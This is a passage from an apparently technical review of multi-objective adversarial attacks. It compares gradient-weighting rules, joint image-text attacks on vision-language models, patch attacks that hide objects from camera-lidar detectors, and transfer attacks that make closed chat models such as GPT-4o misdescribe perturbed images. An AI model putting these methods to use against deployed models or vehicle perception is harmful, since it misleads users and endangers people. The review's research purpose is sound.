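An attacker can avoid this by keeping the combined gradient's direction, but then most pixel values move by less than the budget allows. MGDA's step uses only 7% and 14% of the budget at the first two pixel values. Clipping the image back into the allowed box can also break the guarantee, which may depend on the parts of the step that clipping removes. A budget on the perturbation's Euclidean length causes fewer problems, because the attacker can follow the combined gradient without taking its sign.

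Taking the sign of the combined gradient can also undermine convergence guarantees. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* that a method approaches Pareto-stationary points if each step is a weighted average of the gradients and conflicts with none of them. The sign of such an average may violate either condition. An example with three pixel values shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it fails in an image with 150,000 pixel values.

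### More weight for the objective that lags

Min-max weighting aims to raise the lowest of the losses. Wang and colleagues proposed a version for attacks in 2021:

maximise over δ: the minimum over w of Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ) + (γ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/m)²

The weights wᵢ are again non-negative and add up to 1. With γ = 0, all the weight goes to the objective with the lowest loss, which the attack is presumably failing on. A large γ keeps the weights nearly equal. In the example, A's loss is 4 and B's is 0.1, so B gets all the weight even at γ = 3. The attack works on B alone until the gap between the losses falls below 3, and it still favours B until they are equal. But A's loss may be larger only because of its units, so an attacker needs to put losses as different as depth error and cross-entropy on a common scale before comparing them.

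*Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization* (2025) applies min-max weighting to multi-task models and updates the task weights during the attack. According to the paper, attacks on the overall loss damage some tasks much more than others because they ignore how hard each task is to attack. The paper reports that, on several datasets, its method damages the least-affected task significantly more than existing attacks do.

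Concentrating on the worst case can also waste effort. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) looked for single perturbations to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier on several images at once, treating each image as a separate objective. For groups of four images, min-max weighting fooled the classifier on 50.1% of images and equal weights on 37.5%. For groups of twenty, min-max fell to 14.7% and equal weights only to 24.3%. They found almost no perturbation that worked on every image in a group, so much of min-max's effort probably went to images where the attack could not succeed.

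### Leaving finished goals alone

Bui and colleagues start from the observation that many attacks have a clear point of success. Once a classifier gives the wrong label, raising its loss further achieves nothing. Their task-oriented method checks at every step which goals the attack has met, and adds a penalty to MGDA's problem for putting weight on them:

minimise ‖Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ‖² + λ · [Σ wᵢ² over the met goals + (1 − Σ wᵢ over the unmet goals)² / u]

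Here u is the number of unmet goals. With λ = 0 this is ordinary MGDA, and with a very large λ it is MGDA on the unmet goals alone. A moderate λ leaves some weight on the met goals so that the attack doesn't undo them.

In the main test by Bui and colleagues, one perturbed CIFAR-10 image had to fool four classifiers at once. This problem has the same form as attacking a multi-task model, since several losses depend on one image, though the classifiers were not multi-task models themselves. All of them had been trained to resist attacks. The attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and took 100 steps, each using the sign of the combined gradient. The table shows the percentage of images that fooled all four classifiers when the attack used cross-entropy. Bui and colleagues did not report min-max results for the second set.

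| Rule | Four different designs | Four networks of one design |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21 | 28.17 |
| PCGrad | 28.25 | 28.30 |
| MGDA | 25.16 | 32.50 |
| CAGrad | 30.23 | 35.22 |
| Min-max | 35.75 | – |
| Task-oriented | 38.01 | 41.01 |

Ordinary MGDA did worse than equal weights on the four classifiers with different designs because it gives more weight to short gradients. EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.29 to 7.35 for the others, and MGDA gave it 53% of the weight. The attack then fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%. With four networks of the same design, the gradients had similar lengths and MGDA did better than equal weights.

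Bui and colleagues also traced MGDA's losses during an attack. After about the tenth step, EfficientNet's loss kept rising while the other three fell. They take this as a sign that the attack had reached the Pareto front, where no loss can rise unless another falls. But a small step in MGDA's direction should never lower any loss. Their attack also used a sign step, clipping and an approximate solution for the weights, any of which could explain the fall.

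The task-oriented method's lead is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.3 points across five random seeds. The lead may be slightly overstated, because Bui and colleagues chose λ = 100 after trying several values on this same task. Without further tuning, though, the method also came first on CIFAR-100, with 64.9% against 63.7% for min-max and 55.9% for equal weights. It took about three times as long per image as equal weights.

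The task-oriented method's advantage was much smaller in targeted attacks. Bui and colleagues used ImageNet, a large set of photographs, to attack three classifiers at once, two trained to resist attacks and one ordinary. In the untargeted attack, equal weights fooled all three classifiers on 34.2% of images, MGDA on 44.8% and the task-oriented method on 49.5%. In the targeted attack, the three methods succeeded on between 30.3% and 30.7% of images.

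They don't explain the difference, but the losses may account for it. In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy for the correct label keeps growing after the classifier has switched to a wrong one, and its gradient stays strong. The easily fooled classifier therefore keeps influencing the perturbation unless the method reduces its weight. In a targeted attack, the loss for the chosen label approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident in it, so the gradient shrinks without any reweighting.

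Transfer also reduced the gains. Task-oriented perturbations computed on three classifiers fooled all three on 41.0% of images, compared with 31.7% for equal weights. On three target sets that each contained two new classifiers, the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 1.7 points.

### Taking two tasks in turn

An attacker can also use a second task only to help with the first. In *Sibling-Attack*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2023) altered one person's photograph so that a face-recognition model they could not inspect would match it to someone else. Their surrogate model had a shared trunk with two branches, one for recognition and one for facial attributes, but only recognition counted towards success. They hoped that features useful to both tasks would also matter to other recognition models.

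Li and colleagues took steps on the two branches in turn instead of adding the gradients. Since each step uses only the gradient's sign, neither branch can dominate by having larger gradients. The attack may still oscillate, because steps on one branch may undo some of the progress on the other. To stabilise it, they took four steps on one branch and computed the other branch's gradient at each of the four images. The step on the second branch used the last of these gradients plus 0.01 times the sum of the earlier three.

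They tested these parts on 1,000 pairs of faces from the LFW dataset, with a large budget of 40/255. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two commercial systems wrongly matched. Each row adds a component to the row above.

| Attack | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two losses, separate networks | 69.8 | 37.2 |
| Shared trunk | 77.4 | 45.4 |
| Alternating steps | 95.5 | 51.2 |
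| Stabilised gradients | 96.1 | 59.3 |

The strongest rival attacks, which used two recognition models as surrogates, reached 64.3% on Face++ and 45.6% on Microsoft. Sibling-Attack led the best rival by about 25 percentage points on average across both commercial systems, two datasets and two pairs of surrogates. The 55.77% improvement in the paper's abstract is the same lead in relative terms.

Alternation made the biggest difference on Face++. The last row is harder to interpret, because stabilising the gradients also adds steps on the first branch, and the earlier gradients have so little weight that they can rarely change a pixel's sign. The choice of second task also matters. Against one of the non-commercial targets, attacks that paired recognition with facial landmark detection succeeded 52.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for attacks that used two recognition models.

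### The dispute over whether such methods help

The evidence that these methods help in training is mixed. Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning. But in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that simply adding the task losses worked as well as the specialised methods or better, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. This held when the plain sum was combined with standard single-task techniques for stabilising learning and for regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Their analysis suggests that many of the specialised methods partly act as regularisers.

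The specialised methods have done better in more recent work. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on eight languages, treating each language as a task. They applied MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad separately to blocks of the models' parameters. All three improved the average score by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning with balanced languages.

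This doesn't refute Kurin and colleagues, because the comparison did not include a plain sum with extra regularisation. It is also unclear whether the gains came from resolving conflicts, because two models with very different levels of conflict improved by similar amounts. Meta-Llama-3-8B had severe and lasting conflicts between languages and gained 0.9 to 1.6 points, while Qwen3-8B-Base had only occasional ones and gained 1.1 to 1.4.

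The evidence from training only partly applies to attacks. Regularisation helps a trained network because the network has to work on new data. A white-box attacker needs a perturbation that works on one image and one known model, so regularisation does little to help. In a transfer attack, however, the perturbation has to work on a model the attacker has never seen. Something like regularisation could help there, and may partly explain why Sibling-Attack works.

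Yu and colleagues' argument for PCGrad also changes when the aim is to raise the losses. They say that conflicting gradients harm training only when they also differ greatly in length and the loss curves strongly upwards. A training step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than their gradients predict. Upward curvature helps an attacker because the loss rises by more than the gradient predicts.

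Training methods are designed to reach a point where the combined gradient is zero, but an attack usually reaches the limit of its budget first. Bui and colleagues found that the combined gradient was still large at the end of their attacks.

The plain sum has done worse in attacks than in Kurin and colleagues' training experiments. On NYUv2, both SignTotal and DGBA clearly beat it on average, but by correcting differences in scale, not by removing conflict. In Bui and colleagues' tests, PCGrad performed almost the same as equal weights, which suggests that conflict was not the problem there either. The cosine similarity between the four classifiers' gradients, which is negative when gradients conflict, had averages between 0.34 and 0.44, so PCGrad had almost no conflict to remove.

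All four classifiers were solving the same problem, though, so their gradients should agree. Gradients for depth and segmentation may conflict more often. The stealthy attack on NYUv2 did at least produce perturbations that worsened performance on one task and improved it on the other.

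## Perturbing image and text together, or choosing one input

The attacks on multi-task models change only an image. An attacker can also change the text given to a vision-language model, but then the two changes have to work together even though the attacker finds them in different ways.

Small steps along a gradient work for pixels but not for words. A model turns each word into a vector, and an attacker can compute a gradient for that vector, but a small step away from the vector for "walking" usually doesn't reach the vector for another word. Text attacks therefore search for substitute words. Most of the attacks below use BERT-Attack, which ranks the words in a sentence by how much the model depends on them, then uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate substitutes. With ten substitutes for each word, a twelve-word caption has 120 variants if the attacker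 changes exactly one word and 220,000 if the attacker changes exactly three.

Repeating this search after every step on the image would be slow, so most attacks work on one input at a time. They differ in which input comes first and how much each stage accounts for the other.

### How two changes can cancel

Zhang, Yi and Sang give an example from visual entailment, the task of deciding whether an image supports a sentence. Perturbing the image alone changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they perturbed the image and the text independently, the attack failed.

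Suppose the image perturbation moves the model's joint embedding by a vector a, and the new word moves it by a vector b of the same length. If the two shifts add, the total has length 2‖a‖ · cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. At 60° the total is 1.73 times as long as a. At 120° it is as long as a, so making the second change moves the embedding no further, and at larger angles the two changes together move it less than either would alone. For independent attacks on ALBEF's joint embedding, Zhang, Yi and Sang measured angles anywhere between 0° and 180°.

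Their remedy, Co-Attack, changes the text first because text is harder to optimise. It picks the one-token change that moves the joint embedding furthest while the image is still clean. It then keeps the new text t′ fixed and uses PGD to find an image v′ that suits it:

maximise D(E(v′, t′), E(v, t′)) + α · D(E(v′, t′), E(v, t)) over v′

E is the joint embedding, v and t are the original image and text, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards the effect of the image perturbation alone. The second rewards distance from the original pair, so an image perturbation that undoes the effect of the new word scores badly.

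CLIP doesn't combine the image and text into a joint embedding, so Co-Attack pushes the image embedding away from both its original position and the perturbed text embedding. The image and text embeddings should shift in different directions, because the goal is to move them farther apart.

The table gives the success rates that Zhang, Yi and Sang reported in 2022 for attacks with a budget of 2/255 for the image and one token for the text. For retrieval, the success rate is how often the attack kept a correct caption out of first place.

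| Model and task | Image only | Both, independently | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, entailment | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 |
| TCL, entailment | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 |
| ALBEF, captions (Flickr30K) | 66.10 | 65.70 | 70.60 |
| ALBEF, captions (MSCOCO) | 54.30 | 60.54 | 58.84 |
| CLIP, captions (Flickr30K) | 56.20 | 64.00 | 73.80 |
| CLIP, captions (MSCOCO) | 41.44 | 46.34 | 50.98 |

On entailment, adding an independent text change to the image-only attack made it six to seven points weaker. Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, recovered the loss but beat the image-only attack by only two to four points. Its gain was much larger on CLIP. Zhang, Yi and Sang write that Co-Attack outperforms all the baselines, but on ALBEF with MSCOCO captions, changing image and text independently worked slightly better.

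Other choices mattered at least as much as perturbing both inputs. When the image-only attack on ALBEF also used gradients from five scaled copies of the image, it reached 70.2% on Flickr30K, almost the same as Co-Attack. On entailment, attacking the image succeeded in 42.3% of cases when the attack targeted the joint embedding and in 77.3% when it targeted the model's answer scores.

### Several captions for each image

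Co-Attack assumes that the attacker has access to the target model. In *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), success rates dropped sharply when perturbations made on ALBEF were used against TCL, although the two models have the same architecture. Perturbations of both image and text still transferred better than perturbations of either one alone.

Lu and colleagues traced about half of the failures to images with more than one matching caption. Co-Attack pushes an image away from a single caption, so on another model the perturbed image may still lie close to a different caption of the same scene, and the search then returns a correct result. Of the Co-Attack perturbations that worked on ALBEF, 50.5% failed on TCL in a way that Lu and colleagues linked to another caption.

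Their attack, SGA, gathers several captions for each image and makes copies of the image at different sizes, with some random noise. It then works in three stages:

1. It changes each caption to make it as dissimilar as possible to the clean image.
2. It perturbs the image to lower the total cosine similarity between all the resized copies and all the changed captions.
3. It changes the original caption again, this time to make it dissimilar to the perturbed image.

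SGA reduced the share of failures linked to other captions from 50.5% to 28.9% on TCL, but only from 40.8% to 34.7% on a CLIP model. In retrieval, SGA raised the success rate of transfer from ALBEF to TCL by between 9.78% and 30.21% over earlier attacks.

The second stage resembles an attack on a multi-task model, because every caption gives a gradient for the same pixels. Each cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so differences in units can't make one caption dominate. SGA adds the similarities, which is equivalent to measuring the image's similarity to the sum of the normalised caption embeddings. An image can move far from that sum and still be close to one unusual caption. Min-max weighting would deal with this directly.

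### Changing both inputs only when necessary

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has a public pretrained model and wants to fool a version that someone else fine-tuned on private data. The attacker can't see the fine-tuned parameters but can send inputs to the model and read its answers.

VLATTACK first perturbs the image to make its features as different as possible from those of the clean image in every block of the pretrained model. If the fine-tuned model's answer doesn't change, the attack tries reworded texts with the clean image. If these also fail, it perturbs both together. It goes through the reworded texts, starting with the one closest in meaning to the original, and for each one it updates the image perturbation and queries the model again.

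The table gives some of the success rates. The image-only column is for VLATTACK's own image attack and the text-only column is for BERT-Attack.

| Model and task | Image only | Text only | Co-Attack | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, question answering | 65.20 | 17.24 | 35.13 | 78.05 |
| BLIP, question answering | 25.04 | 21.04 | 14.24 | 48.78 |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 27.16 | 33.08 | 8.70 | 52.66 |
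| OFA, question answering | 54.05 | 10.22 | 51.16 | 78.82 |
| OFA, locating a described object | 54.63 | 19.23 | 30.53 | 73.30 |

The image-only attack beat Co-Attack in all 13 of the paper's multi-modal tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Zhang, Yi and Sang designed Co-Attack for white-box use, but it shows that perturbing a second input can't make up for a weak image attack.

VLATTACK outperforms the single-input attacks partly because it gets more attempts, since it succeeds whenever any of its stages does. On OFA's question answering, the two single-input attacks would together succeed on at most 64.3% of questions, even if they never succeeded on the same one. VLATTACK reached 78.8%, so its combined stage must have added at least 14 points. The combined stage must also have added something on four other tests. On the remaining eight, the two single-input rates add up to more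 than VLATTACK's, so its contribution can't be determined from these figures alone. Yin and colleagues also tried pairing the reworded texts with the perturbed image without updating the image further, which did worse than the full method.

The success rates may also overstate the harm, because many of the changed answers were evidently still acceptable. Yin and colleagues attacked ViLT and asked crowd workers to judge its answers to 650 randomly chosen questions. With VLATTACK, the automatic success rate on this task was 78%, but the workers called 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct. With the strongest competing image attack, the automatic success rate was 50%, and the workers called 28% of the answers definitely wrong.

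### Letting each input guide the other

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoGA*, assume that the attacker has the target's image and text encoders, which are often public, but not the parts that combine their outputs. CoGA changes the image first and moves its embedding away from both its original position and the embedding of the original text. It then chooses which words to change with the help of the perturbed image. A word ranks higher if hiding it changes the text embedding a lot or leaves that embedding far from the perturbed image's. CoGA builds a set of ten candidate texts and selects one using the score

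β · D(text′, image′) − (1 − β) · D(text′, text)

where each name stands for the embedding of that input and a prime marks the changed version. The first term favours a text that no longer matches the image, and the second a text that keeps its meaning. With β = 0.7, the mismatch counts for more.

In CoGA, the word changes depend on the image perturbation, which they never do in Co-Attack. In tests on entailment, Wu and colleagues got the best results by changing the image first. CoGA fooled ALBEF on 36.5% of entailment examples, against 22.6% for Co-Attack. When they switched off the text's influence on the image, the rate fell to 34.4%. When they instead set β to 0, so that the image no longer affected the final choice of text, it fell to 31.5%. With both changes it was 30.4%, so these two forms of guidance account for less than half of CoGA's lead over Co-Attack.

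A larger perturbation budget may explain much of the rest. Wu and colleagues report a budget of 8/255, but their Co-Attack results on CLIP and Flickr30K are almost identical to Zhang, Yi and Sang's results at 2/255 (74.5% and 73.8% for the top caption). CoGA clearly used more than 2/255. Its perturbed images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 34 decibels, which means a typical change of five brightness levels per pixel value. A cap of two levels would keep the ratio above 42. CoGA may also change several words, whereas Co-Attack changed one token in its original tests.

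Another problem with the BLIP comparison is that it omits VLATTACK's success rate of 48.8%, which is higher than CoGA's 44.1%. The success rates for four of the five rival attacks match those in Yin and colleagues' table to the second decimal, so Wu and colleagues probably copied them.

CoGA also works much better when the attacker has the target model's encoders. Wu and colleagues measured its success rate on Flickr30K, averaged over the top one, five and ten captions. CoGA's perturbations computed on ALBEF's encoders succeeded 92.2% of the time on ALBEF, 28.9% on TCL and 9.2% on CLIP. In the same paper, SGA's perturbations from ALBEF reached 44.0% on TCL and 33.8% on CLIP. Guidance from many captions therefore seems to help transfer more than guidance in both directions.

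Wu and colleagues applied the same method to Pengi, a model that answers questions about sound recordings, and succeeded on more than 30% of attempts. They found it less effective on the chat models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

### Aligning the gradients of pixels and words

Another way to coordinate two perturbations is to compare their gradients. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, propose an attack called MMAS, which learns one image perturbation and one text perturbation to use on many inputs. The aim is to make the model give a chosen answer, such as "I am sorry". MMAS minimises

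L + λ · R, where R = ‖∇ᵥL · ∇ₜL‖²

L is the loss for the chosen answer, and the two gradients are for the image and text perturbations. Fang and colleagues say that R encourages their directions to align.

The published formula doesn't do this. The pixel and text gradients have different shapes, so they have no inner product, and the paper doesn't define a shared space for them. If the dot instead means multiplying every entry of one gradient by every entry of the other, R is the product of the gradients' squared lengths and doesn't depend on their directions.

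Even with a shared space, the formula would have the wrong effect. The squared product is the same whether the gradients agree or oppose each other, and because MMAS minimises the sum, R would push them towards being perpendicular. The attacker would also need second derivatives of L to change R, but the paper explains only how to estimate first derivatives, and its printed update rules leave R out. Co-Attack does have a shared space, because it works with the shifts that the image and text changes cause in an embedding, which are vectors of the same length.

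The ablation doesn't settle whether the term helps. It scores LLaVA's answers by their similarity in meaning to the chosen answer:

| Version | Similarity to the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.424 |
| Without the image perturbation | 0.681 |
| Without the text perturbation | 0.693 |
| Without "joint optimization" | 0.793 |
| Full attack | 0.872 |

Two perturbations did better than one here even without joint optimisation. But Fang and colleagues don't say whether removing "joint optimization" means removing only R or also optimising the two perturbations separately. They could have isolated the effect of R by setting λ to 0 and changing nothing else.

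There are other reasons for caution. Fang and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the model's confidence scores, yet L is the negative log of a probability the model assigns. They give the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. On the MSCOCO images, MMAS beats the best rival by exactly 0.050 on all four tasks for three of the four models. Separate measurements would rarely give the same gap twelve times, and Fang and colleagues don't explain it.

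### One sensor against a fused model

Fusion models can combine data from sensors that record the same scene. A self-driving car, for example, may use cameras together with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who found that standard fusion models are vulnerable when an attacker perturbs just one input, even though the other sensor should still show a pedestrian.

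In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar detectors by changing only the camera input. They used adversarial patches, which limit the area an attacker can change but not how much each pixel in that area changes.

To find the parts of the camera image where a perturbation does the most damage, they first optimised a perturbation together with a mask that controls its strength at each point. One loss term pushed the detector's confidence scores towards zero and another kept the mask small, so the mask stayed large only where it was needed. They called a detector object-sensitive if the mask was on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

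For the two globally sensitive models, a patch on the road or another background surface could hide nearby objects. It cut mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.824 to 0.353. A patch attached to the target object worked on all the models and lowered the object's detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. A patch's effect depends on the detector's design. In one test scene, an ordinary patch on the road made the detector BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects but had no effect on another detector, DeepInteraction.

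Detectors that use only lidar are much more accurate than those that use only cameras, so the camera is the less useful sensor for this task. But an attack on the camera can reduce accuracy by more than the camera adds to it. Suppose a detector reports an object when its score exceeds 0.5, and lidar adds 0.6 to the score and the camera adds 0.2. If the camera fails and adds nothing, the score is 0.6 and the detector still reports the object. If an attacker can lower the camera's contribution to −0.4, the score falls to 0.2 and the detector misses the object.

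Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion model is only as strong as its most vulnerable modality. To help identify that modality in their detectors, they use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which they relate to the weight the model gives to the camera. Cost also matters, since tampering with lidar can take laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer, while an attacker can print a patch cheaply.

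In vision-language models, whether the text or the image is easier to attack depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that changing only the text fooled ALBEF on 60.3% of visual questions, and changing only the image fooled it on 41.3%. For caption retrieval on Flickr30K, the rates were 5.0% for text and 59.8% for the image. They suggest that question answering depends more on exact wording than retrieval does.

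Which input is weaker also depends on the attack. On BLIP's question answering, changing the text succeeded 21.0% of the time. That is higher than the 15.9% Wu and colleagues report for PGD on the image, but lower than the 25.0% Yin and colleagues reached with their stronger image attack. One input may therefore look weaker in an experiment only because the attack on it was better.

### Dominance during training

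A model can learn to rely too heavily on one modality. In *See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025), Kwon, Kim and colleagues call this dominant modality bias and show that it hurts vision-language models most when one input is impaired. They trace it to gradients that differ in size or direction. Their training method, BalGrad, reweights the gradients according to each modality's contribution and uses projection to remove conflicts between training objectives.

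BalGrad resembles the balancing in multi-task attacks, but it balances gradients with respect to the model's parameters, whereas an attacker uses gradients with respect to the input. A modality that dominated training won't necessarily have large input gradients afterwards. Since the image and the text have separate perturbation budgets, a large image gradient also doesn't use up any of the text's budget.

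If a model ignores its text input completely, changing the text achieves nothing, so the attacker should perturb the image. In less extreme cases, dominance is a poor guide to which input to attack, as the camera-lidar detectors show.

Balanced training does not necessarily make a model harder to attack. A model that uses both inputs may cope better when one is missing or noisy, but it also gives the attacker a second input that affects the answer. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to attack the same model trained with and without BalGrad, using equally strong attacks on each input.

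## Image perturbations that transfer to closed models

Researchers who attack commercial chat models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with images mostly rely on targeted transfer attacks. They pick a source image x and a target image z that shows something else. Using open image encoders as surrogates, they perturb x until its embedding lies close to z's. Then they send the perturbed image to the closed model and ask for a description. With surrogate encoders f₁, …, fₘ, the problem is:

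minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · [1 − cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(z))] over δ, with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel value k

The formula doesn't include the closed model, so the attack succeeds only if the perturbation affects that model the same way it affects the open encoders. Each of these surrogate encoders acts like a task in a multi-task model, and its weight wᵢ sets how much it contributes.

### A target text or a target image

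AttackVLM, an attack from 2023, starts with a sentence that the attacker wants the model to produce. The attacker then perturbs the image to move its embedding towards a target, which can be the embedding of the sentence or of an image generated from the sentence.

*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two objectives on six open models, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged that the model's answer matched the target text.

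| Model | Match the text | Match a generated image |
|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2 | 72.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7 | 84.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA | 27.6 | 61.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1 | 15.6 |

Matching an image worked better than matching text on all six, probably because a chat model's language part receives image features and never uses the surrogate's text encoder. A perturbation can bring an image closer to a sentence in CLIP's shared space without giving it the features of any real picture of the subject.

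The high rates on some of these models probably overstate how well the attack transfers. Wang and colleagues list settings for three sizes of surrogate, and the victims' vision encoders come in the same three sizes, so surrogate and victim may have been nearly identical. On GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, matching a generated image succeeded on none of 100 image-text pairs, even with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

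### Making perturbations less specific to the surrogate

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier transfer attacks failed. The failed perturbations resembled uniform noise, with no recognisable detail from the target. In about 20% of cases, the closed models gave vague descriptions with words like "blurry" or "abstract".

At every step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of the perturbed image and enlarges it to full size. It then pulls the crop's embedding towards that of the target image or a crop of the target. The attack averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders with equal weights. Because the crops keep changing, the perturbation has to carry the target's features in many parts of the image.

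Li and colleagues also found that matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the closed models. Gradient balancing can only use information from the surrogates, so it could improve their losses while making the attack less successful on the closed models.

A drawback of random crops is that they make the gradient unstable from step to step. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured M-Attack's gradients at successive steps and found them almost perpendicular, even though the crops overlap. Vision transformers, the usual design for these encoders, split an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every patch and therefore the gradient.

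Perpendicular gradients don't conflict, so conflict removal would leave them as they are. The problem is noise, and M-Attack-V2, the improved version by Zhao and colleagues, averages the gradients of several crops at each step. If the crop-specific part of a gradient has variance σ² and these parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance after averaging K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

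With ten crops, this is 10% of the original variance if ρ = 0 and 19% if ρ = 0.1. M-Attack-V2 also reuses gradients from earlier steps and replaces the heavily cropped target with a set of similar images. The cosine similarity between successive gradients rises from near zero to about 0.2.

AnyAttack trains a network to produce the perturbations instead of optimising each one separately. The training is self-supervised, so it needs no labels, and uses LAION-400M, a very large set of web images. One research group measured its success rate on the open model LLaVA-1.6-7B as 38.4% in 2025 and 2.3% in 2026, both times with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The 2025 figure for GPT-4o was 8.2%.

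Wang and colleagues' SGHA-Attack generates a pool of images from the target text, keeps the five that fit the text best, and aligns the perturbed image with them at several of the encoder's intermediate layers as well as at its output. Another loss term aligns the intermediate image features with those of the target text. The attack therefore combines several losses on the same pixels, with fixed weights that Wang and colleagues chose separately for each type of encoder.

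They also added these losses to M-Attack and tested the combination on 100 image-text pairs. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the added losses raised M-Attack's success rate from 47% to 79% on GPT-4o, from 45% to 67% on Gemini 2.0 and from 7% to 26% on Claude 3.5. At 8/255, the combined attack reached only 20%, 8% and 3%, respectively. These runs also used 100 steps instead of 300, which may explain part of the drop.

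*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes FOA-Attack, which adds a comparison between parts of the perturbed image and parts of the target image. A vision transformer produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. FOA-Attack groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters, then pairs the clusters of the two images using optimal transport, a method for matching two sets with the smallest total distance. It then reduces both this total distance and the distance between the whole-image vectors.

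### How much depends on the definition of success

Li and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeds more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In such tests, the closed model describes both the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. M-Attack's threshold for success was 0.3. The judge's instructions define scores between 0.3 and 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions", so some of these successes are loose matches.

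Jia and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, which requires the same main subject, and also reported results for other thresholds. The table gives success rates in per cent for 1,000 image pairs at 16/255.

| Minimum score | M-Attack on GPT-4o | FOA-Attack on GPT-4o | FOA-Attack on Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 94.8 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.7 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 6.3 |
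| 0.9 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 0.7 |

The attacks often make GPT-4o report the wrong subject but rarely make it describe the whole target scene. Results were similar in a test with three keywords per target image. On 100 images, FOA-Attack got at least one keyword into GPT-4o's description 92% of the time and all three 27% of the time.

### Surrogates as tasks

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal, and the best choice depends on the closed model. Jia and colleagues ran AttackVLM with one CLIP encoder at a time, again at 16/255 with a threshold of 0.5:

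| Surrogate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 39.7 | 28.9 | 0.3 |

The best surrogate encoder depended on the closed model being attacked. The one that worked best against GPT-4o was nearly useless against Claude 3.5, and the one that worked worst against GPT-4o did best on Claude 3.5. M-Attack, which weighted all three encoders equally, reached only 6.0% on Claude 3.5, barely more than the older attack with ViT-B/32 alone. To choose the best weights, an attacker would need to know which surrogate most resembles the closed model, and this can't be determined from the surrogates' losses.

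FOA-Attack sets the weights from the losses anyway. Jia and colleagues treat each encoder as a separate task and argue that equal weights let the easily aligned encoders dominate. They measure each encoder's progress by the ratio of its current loss to its loss one step earlier:

Sᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(t − 1)

wᵢ = m · exp(Sᵢ(t)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ(t)/T)

Here m is the number of encoders, and T, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights depend on the loss ratios. If an encoder's loss falls quickly, its ratio is small and its weight drops. A targeted attack lowers its losses, as training does and WGD does not, so the rule shifts weight to the encoders whose losses fall more slowly, as intended.

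The idea belongs to multi-task learning. The formula seems to match Dynamic Weight Average, a rule for weighting tasks in training, though Jia and colleagues cite no multi-task training method as its source.

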